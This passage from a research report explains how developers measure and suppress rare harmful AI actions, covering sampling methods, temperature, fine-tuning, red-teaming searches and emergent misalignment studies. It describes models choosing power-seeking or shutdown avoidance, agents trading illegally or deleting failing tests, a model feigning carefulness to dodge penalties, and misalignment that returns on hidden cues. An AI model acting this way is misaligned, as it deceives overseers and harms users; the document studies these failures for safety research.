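Unequal weights also make false alarms worse. An ordinary refusal is at least about as probable under the original as under the substitute, so its weight is around 1 or more. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 500 answers, the error adds about 1/500 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate in the example.

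The correction gives the right estimate on average if the substitute can produce every harmful answer the original can. Mixing some of the original's probabilities into the substitute's guarantees this. But the estimate can still be too low most of the time.

### When the substitute is a poor match

Suppose half of a model's harmful answers are insults and half are dangerous instructions, and the substitute often writes insults but almost never writes dangerous instructions. The harmful answers in a sample of 500 will then almost always be insults only, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the very rare samples that include dangerous instructions, those answers have such large weights that the estimate is far too high. These overestimates offset the more common underestimates, so the estimate is correct on average.

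In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using a model small enough to find the true rates by counting. They drew 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts, a billion in total, and searched them for text patterns such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. They made 21 tasks from these, with true rates between about one in 100,000 and one in ten. Each method tries to build a sampler that produces the behaviour at least 10% of the time, with examples that resemble those the original model produces by itself.

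None of the methods both used little compute and gave accurate results. Those that wrote a special system prompt or steered the activations stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model. Fine-tuning on real examples of the behaviour eventually did better, but it took about a million uses to catch up. When Xun and colleagues used the samplers to estimate the true rates from 960 samples, the best prompting methods were wrong by a factor of 20 to 90 on average. Samplers that closely matched the original model typically had very little error, while the others mostly gave estimates that were too low.

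Fine-tuning misestimated the rate by a factor of about four at its largest budget, nearly four million uses of the model. Simple counting would have been better at that budget, because even a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 turns up about 30 times in three million responses, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. The fine-tuned sampler is more useful for producing further examples than for measuring how rare they are.

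Angell and colleagues probably had an easier problem. Their models could already write the harmful answer but usually refused, so weakening refusal made that answer more likely and changed little else. There is no similar mechanism to weaken that would make a model mention goblins more often, and there may be none that would make a rare character appear more often either.

Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that seem more typical of rare characters. They asked the model how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. A judge model classified about one response in 4,500 as directly encouraging the user to commit suicide, and about one in 1,200 as falsely claiming that the model had a human body or past. This is one question put to a very small model, but it shows that a harmless question can, in rare cases, produce seriously harmful output. Every method in the benchmark did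 worse on these two behaviours than on the text patterns.

### From tested requests to untested ones

The rate measured for one request may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. With the most effective rewording, the chance was 19%. The first figure is too small to confirm by repeated sampling, and the second is the highest of 25, but the gap is so wide that tenfold errors would hardly matter.

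An average over many requests can therefore hide a few that carry most of the risk, and a larger deployment will include worse requests than any test did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse. They start by estimating each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 requests will contain roughly the one-in-1,000 worst case, so they have to extrapolate from the test results to the one-in-100,000 worst case that a deployment with 100,000 requests will contain.

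The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel shape. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For high scores, the Gumbel shape implies that

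log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with constants a and b. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer requests.

The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast is 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have shown no harm.

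Jones and colleagues tried this on automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst request, their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests rather than the ten with the highest probabilities, did so 72% of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which a program can calculate exactly without sampling. This leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

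They also made forecasts for system prompts that are closer to persona prompts. They generated 100,000 that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a field of work and a personality, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools, but the forecasts suggest that the probability of a bad choice varies between system prompts in a regular pattern too.

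All these forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. The forecasts cannot account for new kinds of requests, and an agent's actions keep creating contexts that no tester wrote.

### Searching for realistic failures

To fix a rare failure, a developer needs examples of it. Automated attacks can produce examples, but often with inputs that no ordinary user would type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for whole categories of request, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model writes descriptions of categories and another writes realistic requests that fit them, both trained on 1.4 million real user messages. A third model scores how badly each answer breaks a given rule, such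 as a rule against sexism. The search then concentrates on categories with high average scores.

Rahn and colleagues tested two versions of the search, one based on reinforcement learning and one in which a language model looks for what the worst requests have in common. With 102,400 requests each, both found worse categories than random sampling did in every comparison. On the rule against advocating AI supremacy, the best category that random sampling found for Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9, while the two searches reached 11.7 and 10.9. The scores have no natural unit, but the failures behind them are easy to recognise:

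- Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity when asked in Chinese for a long timeline of future technology.
- GPT-4.1-Mini recommended home-made blades and lockpicks when asked for a list of prison survival tools.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, reminisced about its childhood in China.

The last one looks like a human author taking over from the Assistant. Schoolchildren in China write essays on this subject, usually in the first person, so the request is evidence about who is writing. The timeline could likewise lead the model to write as a science fiction author. Rahn and colleagues instead suspect that models learn accidental links between a topic, language or format and a way of behaving, because developers assemble post-training data from separate collections. Both explanations could be true, since an accidental link could also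 change which character the model plays.

A program can also search over the model's answers by favouring, at each token, words that are likely under both the model's usual prompt and a second prompt that asks for the misbehaviour. In simulated conversations, combining this search with automatic revision of the simulated user's messages raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100% of the maximum. The replies remained about as probable under the unmodified model as before.

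Neither kind of search measures how often a failure happens. A category of requests adds to the overall failure rate by its share of real traffic multiplied by the failure rate within it. If one request in 10,000 is for prison survival tools and half the answers to those requests are bad, the category adds one bad answer per 20,000 requests.

### From single answers to long runs

Most of these measurements cover single answers, and many cover requests that openly ask for harm. The invented figure of one harmful act in 100,000 actions describes an agent doing harm unprompted during ordinary work, so a rate measured on answers to dangerous requests can't replace it.

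Angell and colleagues show how importance sampling could extend to several turns. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q over all the model's turns, with another model playing the user. In a long run, this product becomes unstable. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio typically varies by only 0.1 from one action to the next, independently. Over 10,000 actions, the logarithm of the product varies by about 10. The weights of two runs will then typically differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and a handful of runs will determine the estimate. Changing the model for only a short part of the run would limit the variation in the weights, but the researcher would need to know which part mattered.

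In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to rare events in an agent's sequence of actions. They search for small changes to the model's parameters that make the event more likely but still leave a working language model. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they had also estimated independently. The two models they used had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies use as agents.

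*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique called multilevel splitting, which does not need a substitute that produces the event often. In its general form, a program runs many simulations, keeps those that come closest to the event, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the simulations pass each of six stages, the event has a probability of about one in a million, even though passing any single stage is not rare. The program needs a score for how close each simulation has come to the event. This score could be based on intermediate steps if an agent first skips a backup, then a test and then a request for permission. If an agent works normally for 4,000 steps and then deletes the database, there are no intermediate stages to select on.

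## Does a lower temperature remove rare harmful actions?

Rare harmful actions come from the tail of a model's distribution, so a developer could try to prevent them by sampling from the tail less often. The simplest way is to lower the temperature, which needs no retraining and affects every token the model writes. This works well against some rare harmful actions, but it makes harm more likely in some contexts.

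### How temperature changes the odds

If the model gives a token v the probability p(v), a program running at temperature T samples that token with probability

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every possible token u. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 the program squares them and rescales the squares to add up to one, which makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones much rarer. As T falls to zero, the most probable token takes all the probability, which gives greedy decoding.

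Suppose an agent chooses between a harmless action with a probability of 99.9% and a harmful one with a probability of 0.1%. (Treating a whole action as a single choice keeps the arithmetic simple.) At temperature 0.5, the probability of the harmful action becomes

0.001² / (0.001² + 0.999²) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. Over 1,000 such choices, the chance of any harm falls from about 63% to about 0.1%.

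A lower temperature also reduces the risk from the erratic author in the earlier examples. If the model draws a new author at every step, the chance of harm over 10,000 actions falls from 9.5% to about one in a million. Greedy decoding would prevent this author's harmful actions even if the model were certain that the erratic author was writing, because each of the author's actions is 99% likely to be harmless.

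The reduction is smaller when there are many harmless options. If the model divides the harmless 99.9% evenly among 100 different actions, each has a probability of about 1%. Temperature 0.5 then lowers the probability of the harmful action from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a tenfold reduction instead of a thousandfold one.

Truncation removes the least likely tokens altogether. In top-p sampling, the program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.95, a harmful option at 0.1% is never sampled if a single harmless option has the other 99.9%. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens, k.

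Top-p sampling truncates the choices for each token separately, and a harmful command usually takes several tokens. Suppose a command needs three unusual tokens in a row, each with a 6% chance against 94% for the usual token. With a threshold of 95%, top-p sampling keeps the unusual token every time, because the usual token alone falls short of the threshold. The command therefore keeps its full probability of about one in 4,600.

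### When a lower temperature makes harm more likely

Lowering the temperature favours whatever is already likely, and sometimes that is the harmful action. An agent's context might contain several earlier harmful actions, or a summary that leaves out an important rule. If the next action then has a 60% chance of being harmful, temperature 0.5 raises the chance to about 69%:

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69

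Greedy decoding raises it to 100%.

Greedy decoding can choose a harmful action even when that action is unlikely. Suppose an agent would act safely 90% of the time, but it can express the safe action in ten ways, each with a 9% chance, and the harmful action in only one way, with a 10% chance. Greedy decoding picks the harmful action because it is the most probable single option.

| Temperature | Harm at 0.1%, one safe option | Harm at 60%, one safe option | Harm at 10%, ten safe options |
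|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 55% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 69% | 11% |
| 0.2 | almost 0% | 88% | 14% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The problem in the last column arises only if the safe wordings start with different tokens. If all ten start with the same token, that token has a 90% probability and greedy decoding picks it.

Lowering the temperature makes harm depend less on chance and more on the context. If 1,000 copies of an agent each reach a context where a harmful action has a 60% chance, about 600 of them take it at temperature 1, and all 1,000 take it with greedy decoding. If the chance is 40%, greedy decoding reduces the number from about 400 to zero.

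Whether greedy decoding raises or lowers total harm depends on how much harm comes from the few contexts where it is likely and how much comes from small chances elsewhere. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 decisions have a 60% chance of harm. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely action, so it causes harm in all 10 of those decisions and in none of the others. If the other decisions each have a 0.1% chance of harm, greedy decoding reduces the total from about 16 harmful acts to 10. If they each have only a 0.01% chance, it increases the total from about 7 to 10.

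Running a greedy agent 300 times from the same context should also give the same result each time, so the 300 runs amount to a single trial. The N in the 3/N rule then counts different contexts, and a tester has to search for the contexts that lead to harmful actions instead of rerunning one context until a harmful action is sampled.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole runs

The program applies the formula to one token at a time, without accounting for what might follow. A different method would sharpen the distribution over whole runs by replacing the probability P(x) of each complete run x with P(x)^(1/T) and rescaling. The two methods can have opposite effects.

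Suppose an agent faces a failing software test. It has a 55% chance of editing the code, in one of ten equally likely ways, and a 45% chance of deleting the test, which it can do in only one way. Sharpening each choice separately at temperature 0.5 lowers the chance of deletion from 45% to 40%. Sharpening whole runs at the same temperature raises the chance of deletion to 87%, because each run with an edit has a probability of only 5.5%.

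Neither method is safer in general. If there were ten ways to cheat, with a total probability of 55%, and one honest way, sharpening each choice would raise the chance of cheating to 60%, while sharpening whole runs would lower it to 13%. In practice, programs sharpen each token choice, because sharpening whole runs would require adding up the probabilities of every possible run.

An author's average weight across runs stays fixed during a run only at temperature 1. Suppose author A has a weight of 60% and always begins with "Certainly", while author B has 40% and always begins with "Whatever". At temperature 1, 60% of runs become A's and 40% become B's. Greedy decoding always begins with "Certainly", so every run becomes A's. This removes rare authors at the start of a run, but if the context has already given a harmful author the largest weight, that author keeps it for the rest of the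 run.

### What tests of refusal have found

Most experiments on temperature and safety test whether models refuse harmful requests, and their results seem to conflict. An early comparison, *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), found almost no effect. It tested six models on 440 unsafe instructions at temperature 0.7 and again with greedy decoding. The share of instructions they carried out changed by between −3 and +5 percentage points, and four of the six carried out slightly more with greedy decoding. With 440 instructions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

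*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares temperatures 0 and 0.7 on the same instructions, using two small models and many fine-tuned copies of them. The Llama-3.2-1B versions always carried out more of the instructions on average at 0.7, while the Mistral-7B versions showed no discernible difference. Even for Llama, the result depended on the random seed for fine-tuning, and the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one copy might have reached the opposite conclusion.

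An average over many requests can hide large changes in individual ones. Lowering the temperature may stop a model from giving a rare harmful answer to one request and make a likely harmful answer to another request certain, with little effect on the average. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, looked for such changes by giving four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests, five times each at four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and a request counted as a flip if its five answers did not all get the same label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose steadily with temperature:

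| Temperature | Requests with a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% |
| 1 | 23.6% |

Yet full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen warns that answers at that temperature may have been less coherent, and therefore less useful to someone who wanted to do harm. Flips also measure consistency rather than safety, since a model that complied with every request would have a flip rate of zero.

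Greedy decoding makes no random choices, so it should never produce a flip. But Llama gave identical text all five times for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Larsen suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor handles many requests at once. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The judge model also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers.

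In *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), higher temperatures looked clearly less safe. For a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of requests for which all five sampled answers were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p and top-k made little difference.

That measure would tend to fall as temperature rises even if the average answer stayed equally safe. At temperature 0, five answers to the same request are nearly identical, so if one is safe, the others usually are too. At a higher temperature the answers vary more, so it is more likely that at least one of the five is unsafe. For a service that answers millions of requests, the chance of an occasional unsafe answer is the relevant risk. Jiang and colleagues also report that safety worsened more generally as temperature rose, so the extra variation probably doesn't fully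 explain the drop.

The most recent study tests whether refusals survive at very high temperatures. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took requests that seven models had refused with greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. At temperature 2, on average, 91.9% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals. But 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. At temperature 1, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%.

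This comparison includes only requests that greedy decoding refused, so random sampling can only reduce the number of refusals. It leaves out any requests that greedy decoding would comply with but random sampling would sometimes refuse. Some of the refused requests were harmless, so not every switch from refusing to complying was a safety failure.

Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep the greedy refusals while still giving varied answers to other requests. Their method starts each answer greedily and compares the first few tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, it continues greedily. As soon as they stop matching, it discards those tokens and samples normally at the high temperature. At temperature 2, this raised the average share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other requests. The method doesn't help when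 the greedy answer already complies.

The method works because refusals are worded so similarly. In one of the test sets, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". Refusing usually corresponds to the option in the earlier example that had a single wording, so a low temperature favours it. An agent working on an ordinary task may have dozens of safe next actions that all start differently. Tests of refusal could therefore overstate how much a lower temperature would protect an agent.

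Like the comparison by Angell and colleagues of greedy answers with 10,000 samples, these tests also cover only harm that someone asked for.

### Temperature in a simulated trading agent

Fewer experiments vary an agent's temperature. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) varied it in a scripted scenario where an agent can trade illegally on inside information. They ran seven models 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

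The effect depended on the model:

- DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures.
- Qwen3 235B rose from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above.
- Mistral Small 3.2 traded illegally in 59% to 76% of runs, with a slight decline as the temperature rose.
- Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature.

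Qwen resembles the example in which harm is the less likely option and a low temperature suppresses it, while Mistral resembles the one in which harm is the more likely option. DeepSeek's peak at 0.6 is harder to explain, because with only two options the chance of harm moves in only one direction as the temperature rises. The peak probably comes from the many tokens that the model writes before it acts.

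At temperature 0, all 300 runs should have ended the same way, since they started from the same context. A rate of 5.3% means about 16 runs ended differently from the rest. Libert and colleagues found that repeating a set of 300 runs changed the rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, and that lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. A failure with greedy decoding will therefore repeat in most copies of an agent, but not always in all of them.

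Wording affected the rate of illegal trading more than temperature did. At a fixed temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B's rate ranged from 0% to 88.7% across versions of the scenario that presented the same decision in different words, whereas the largest change from temperature in any model was 48 percentage points. A developer who found a safe temperature for one version would therefore know little about whether it was safe for another. The models that always refused may also have learned to recognise this scenario, which other researchers had published earlier.

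Even so, this experiment is better evidence about agents than the refusal tests, because the harm is an action taken during a task. But it tests only one decision at the end of a scripted history, and the models that traded illegally did so often at ordinary temperatures. It therefore can't show how temperature affects an action that an agent takes once in 100,000 steps.

### Repetition at low temperatures

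Low temperatures can also make a model repeat the same text without end. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, on problems from a mathematics competition. A response counted as looping if some string of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, smaller ones more often. At low temperature, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion in 37%.

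One cause of this repetition has the same structure as the example with ten safe wordings. Suppose there are n kinds of problem, each with its own correct next step. In the training data, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and restates a known fact with probability p. Pipis and colleagues prove that a model unable to tell the n kinds apart will learn to give each correct step a probability of (1 − p)/n, but will still give restating the fact a probability of p. If n is 10 and p is 10%, each correct step gets 9% and restating gets 10%. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, which leaves the model in much the same situation, so it restates the fact again.

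The proof holds even if the easy option is harmful. An agent that can't work out which of many repairs a program needs may still know that deleting the failing test makes the error go away. Greedy decoding would then favour deletion even if most people in the training data would have repaired the program.

Once a loop starts, the repeated text makes further repetition more likely, much as one rude message makes the next more likely. An agent in a loop could waste money by reading the same file hundreds of times or, worse, send the same payment twice.

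Raising the temperature helps a model leave a loop, but it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues found that at high temperatures, where looping had largely stopped, small models trained to imitate a larger one still wrote much longer responses than the larger model did. A temperature low enough to suppress unlikely outputs may also keep a reasoning model in a loop and stop it from finishing its work.

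### Can developers still change the temperature?

Developers can't lower the temperature of several widely used models. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had to test OpenAI's o1 models at a temperature of 1 because OpenAI did not let users change it. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* allows changes but strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning. Two later Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k value that a developer sets, according to a blog post by the software developer Schmalbach.

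Anthropic has made the same change in Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, which ignore all three settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Developers instead get a setting for how much a model reasons. In Claude Opus 5.5, an effort parameter controls the depth of thinking, and users can no longer turn thinking off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

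A request that still sets a low temperature may therefore run without an error but lack the protection its developer expected. Schmalbach points out this risk for existing Gemini software. Developers who run open models on their own computers can still choose any temperature, but if the model reasons at length, they have to check that it doesn't loop.

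## Does fine-tuning remove rare harmful actions?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters and so changes the probabilities it assigns to actions, whereas lowering the temperature only rescales the existing probabilities. In theory, fine-tuning could make a harmful action as rare as a developer wants. How rare the action becomes in practice depends on whether it appears during training and, if it doesn't, on how the model generalises from the behaviour that does.

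### How fine-tuning changes a small probability

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good behaviour and train the model to predict them, using the same loss as in pre-training. If no example contains a certain harmful act, any probability the model gives that act raises the loss, but only slightly when the act is rare. Removing an act with a probability of one in 10,000 would lower the loss by about 0.0001 nats per example, so supervised training creates almost no pressure to remove that act in particular.

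Reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs. The model writes an answer or completes a run x, and a grader (a program or another model) gives it a reward r(x). The optimiser then makes outputs with high rewards more likely and outputs with low rewards less likely. Without any limit, this would end with a model that produces only the highest-scoring output. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and maximise

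(average of r(x)) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the original model's distribution, π is the new one and β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for whole agent runs.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) acts as the likelihood, the evidence that x is the kind of output the developer wants. As with the rude messages in the office example, the odds between two outputs change by a fixed factor, which here is exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose a harmful act has a probability of one in 10,000, all the alternatives earn the same reward as each other, and β is 1:

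| Reward for the harmful act, compared with the alternatives | Its probability after training |
|---|---|
| 10 lower | 4.5 in a billion |
| 5 lower | 1 in 1.5 million |
| the same | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 higher | 1.5% |
| 10 higher | 69% |

If the harmful action's reward is 10 lower, the chance of harm over 10,000 actions falls from 63% to about 0.005%. A larger β weakens this effect because the penalty preserves the original model's bad behavior along with the good. With β = 10, the same difference in reward would lower the probability of harm per action only to 1 in 27,000.

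If the grader can't distinguish a harmful act from a good one, training doesn't make the act less likely. Suppose the grader never recognises 1% of a model's harmful acts. Training can then reduce the total by at most a factor of 100, however severely the grader penalises the rest. A character that only pretends to be careful also avoids the penalty while it keeps up the pretence, because it earns the same rewards as a careful one.

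Fine-tuning on short runs can also leave rare harmful actions in place. The erratic author from the earlier examples has a weight of 0.1% and does harm in one of every 100 actions. This author completes a ten-action training run without doing harm 90% of the time, and then earns full reward. Even if training eliminated every ten-action run that contained harm, the author's weight would fall only to 0.09%. The formula doesn't determine what the model would do at the eleventh action.

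The formula also describes the ideal end of training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some patterns in how reward grows during real training. The fall to 4.5 in a billion is therefore calculated for ideal training and isn't a forecast of what real training will achieve.

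### Acts too rare to appear in training

Reinforcement learning directly penalises only what the model does during training. If an act occurs in one run in ten million, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a million training runs, in which case the grader will have nothing to penalise.

More common harmful acts do appear in training, but each penalty makes the act rarer, so the next penalty takes longer to arrive. Suppose an act starts at one in 10,000 runs and its probability halves every time the grader penalises it. The first halving takes about 10,000 runs, the second 20,000 and the third 40,000. After six halvings and 630,000 runs, the act occurs once in 640,000 runs, and the next halving would take about 640,000 more. A million training runs can therefore reduce an act's rate to roughly one in a million, about the lowest rate that a test of a million runs could detect.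 Reaching 4.5 in a billion this way would take about 220 million runs.

Developers can speed this up by placing the model in situations that make the act more likely, for example with prompts written to provoke it. They then need the penalty to carry over from those situations to ordinary ones.

These calculations treat each act separately, but in a real network, penalising one act also changes the probability of others. If a penalty for a rude email makes the model less likely to write as a spiteful author, everything else that author might do becomes rarer too, including acts that never appeared in training. This kind of generalisation is the only way fine-tuning can suppress acts that are too rare to be sampled.

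### When a narrow lesson changes the whole character

Fine-tuning can change a model far beyond the subject of its examples, as the case of the car-maintenance advice and the toxic persona feature showed. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025, when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

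A comparison dataset contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on that dataset behaved normally in the standard tests. This makes sense if the model infers who is writing, because slipping a security hole into an unsuspecting user's code is strong evidence of malice, while writing one for a teacher who asked for it is almost none.

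Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model misaligned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got misaligned answers from models they had trained to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers bad intent from the odd answers, but a general shift away from the usual Assistant would produce much the same results.

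The effect of narrow fine-tuning also varies between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before the fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. That fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out tendencies the model already had, more easily in some contexts than in others.

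Tan and colleagues used the same reasoning to prevent the damage. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts also included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals.

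One way to reduce emergent misalignment is to add the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. This greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on unpopular tastes. The proposed explanation is that the sentence makes the bad examples less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. In terms of the mixture, if the prompt already specifies a malicious author, malicious text is no evidence about who writes when the prompt is absent. A prompt that described the bad behaviour worked, but a similar-looking one that didn't mention it had no such effect.

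A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a similar result for a training signal that favoured playful, brief answers. A model trained with an instruction to be brief was almost as playful as one trained without it, but showed almost none of that model's brevity.

This only partly solves the problem for an agent. The inoculated models no longer behaved maliciously in general, but they still wrote insecure code without being asked to.

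### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. The remedies were mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and then repeated the questions with a cue from the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was often just an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

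| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard test | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for educational purposes | near zero | 7.1% |

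The last row revises the earlier finding about the teacher's request. Those models only seemed unaffected, because the standard questions didn't mention a class.

An ordinary topic can be a cue. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The model had learned to associate fish with a harmful kind of author, and it applied this to requests unrelated to recipes.

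Inoculation prompts can also become cues. In one experiment, the training data included 90 questions in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked a question in that format. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most copies, but restoring the prompt raised the rate to almost 100%. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also made them give the name Hitler at substantial rates, although the rates varied widely between copies trained with different random seeds.

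That result suggests that the model has linked the character to prompts of a certain kind, whatever they ask for. The result would be hard to explain if the model treated a prompt as a sensible description of the author. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this interpretation. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when the activations they produced were closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and this closeness predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone. A developer therefore can't reliably find the dangerous cues by reading the prompts.

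Training on the model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, may leave a weaker link between the training prompt and misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned if the training examples came from another model, compared with 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. With its own examples, similar prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on its own outputs also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but it did not help Qwen3-32B.

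Even the smallest rate in the table could matter over a long run. If an agent met such a cue ten times in 10,000 actions and did harm in 0.41% of those cases, its chance of doing harm at least once would be about 4%. Misaligned answers to questions are not the same as harmful actions, so this calculation only illustrates how a model that passes the standard tests could still be risky as an agent.

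### Changing what the model expects of an AI

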